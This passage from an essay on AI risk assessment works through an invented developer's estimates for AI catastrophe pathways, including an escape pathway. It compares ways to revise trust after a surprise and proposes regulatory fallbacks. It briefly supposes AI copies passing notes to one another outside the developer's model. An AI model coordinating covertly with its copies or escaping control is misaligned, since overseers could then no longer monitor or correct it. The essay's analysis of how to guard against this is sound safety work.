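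| Zone | Unmodeled near-misses out of ten | Probability if the method omits 5 percent | Probability if it omits half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 or 1 | 91 percent | 1 percent |
| Amber | 2 or 3 | 9 percent | 16 percent |
| Red | 4 or more | 0.1 percent | 83 percent |

Ten near-misses are usually enough to distinguish a good list from a very poor one, so a developer doesn't need as much data as a bank to use such a scale. But if a single near-miss came close to catastrophe, the developer should act on it without waiting for nine more.

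### Cutting all, some or none

People who agree that a surprise should reduce trust may still disagree about which estimates to adjust. One option is to adjust every estimate by the same factor, as the Basel multiplier does. This is quick and hard to manipulate, and it does not require anyone to know which assumptions the estimates share. It also covers errors hidden in experts' judgment. But it leaves the order of the pathways unchanged, so it does not help the developer decide what to fix.

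Correcting only the estimates that relied on the failed assumption is more precise, but it ignores the omission as evidence about the method that produced the list of failure modes. A developer that missed the notes passed between copies of the AI may well have missed other mechanisms.

In the invented example, these two kinds of correction work better together. Suppose tracing the failed assumption raises the estimate for the escape pathway from 1 to 3 in 10,000, so the three listed pathways total 6 in 10,000. All the totals below include the expected risk from omitted mechanisms under the original two hypotheses, and are calculated before the developer estimates the new pathway.

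| Response to the surprise | Estimated total, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 |
| Double every listed estimate | 9.9 |
| Correct the escape pathway only | 7.5 |
| Lower trust in the list only | 6.9 |
| Correct the escape pathway and lower trust in the list | 10.4 |

Either correction alone leaves the total under the developer's ceiling, but both together put it over. One changes an estimate on the list, and the other accounts for failure modes the list omits. Doubling every estimate gives a similar total, but partly by raising estimates that the notes did not affect.

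The most radical option is to stop using the numbers for decisions. Its supporters can argue that P(X | not A) is usually a guess and that a small change in trust can reverse the result. They might add that the formula could forbid almost anything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues reply that we have no more reason to think dropping the pencil would destroy the world than to think holding it would, so the two risks cancel. AI is different because people can describe specific ways it could cause a catastrophe.

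*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment that discusses both AI and the Challenger launch, argues that when a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A developer that discards its risk model must still decide whether to run its agents, and will probably rely on someone's unstated guess about the risk.

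This is a good argument against discarding the numbers, but it doesn't justify using them for every decision. The invented developer's total could be 7 or 14 in 10,000, depending on assumptions that nobody can check, so the developer can't use it to show that the risk is below a ceiling of 10 in 10,000. The developer can still use the model to compare safeguards. For instance, sealing off the shared file store is a good idea under any of these assumptions.

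Investigating uncertainty can be worthwhile even when it produces no usable number. Beauchemin and Staley (2026) argue this in *Uncertainty*, using the history of measuring the speed of light. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence could improve a safety case even though the resulting figures were hard to defend. A developer that tries to estimate P(A) will at least have to write down what would make its model unsound.

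Banking rules offer a precedent for what to do when a model is no longer good enough to show that a limit has been met. A trading desk that loses permission to use its model can keep trading, but it must follow a standard rule it did not design. A regulator could set a similar fallback for AI, such as requiring every agent to run without internet access or shared services until an outside team has rebuilt the list of pathways. The developer would know in advance what it stood to lose and could not avoid the restriction by recalculating its own risk.
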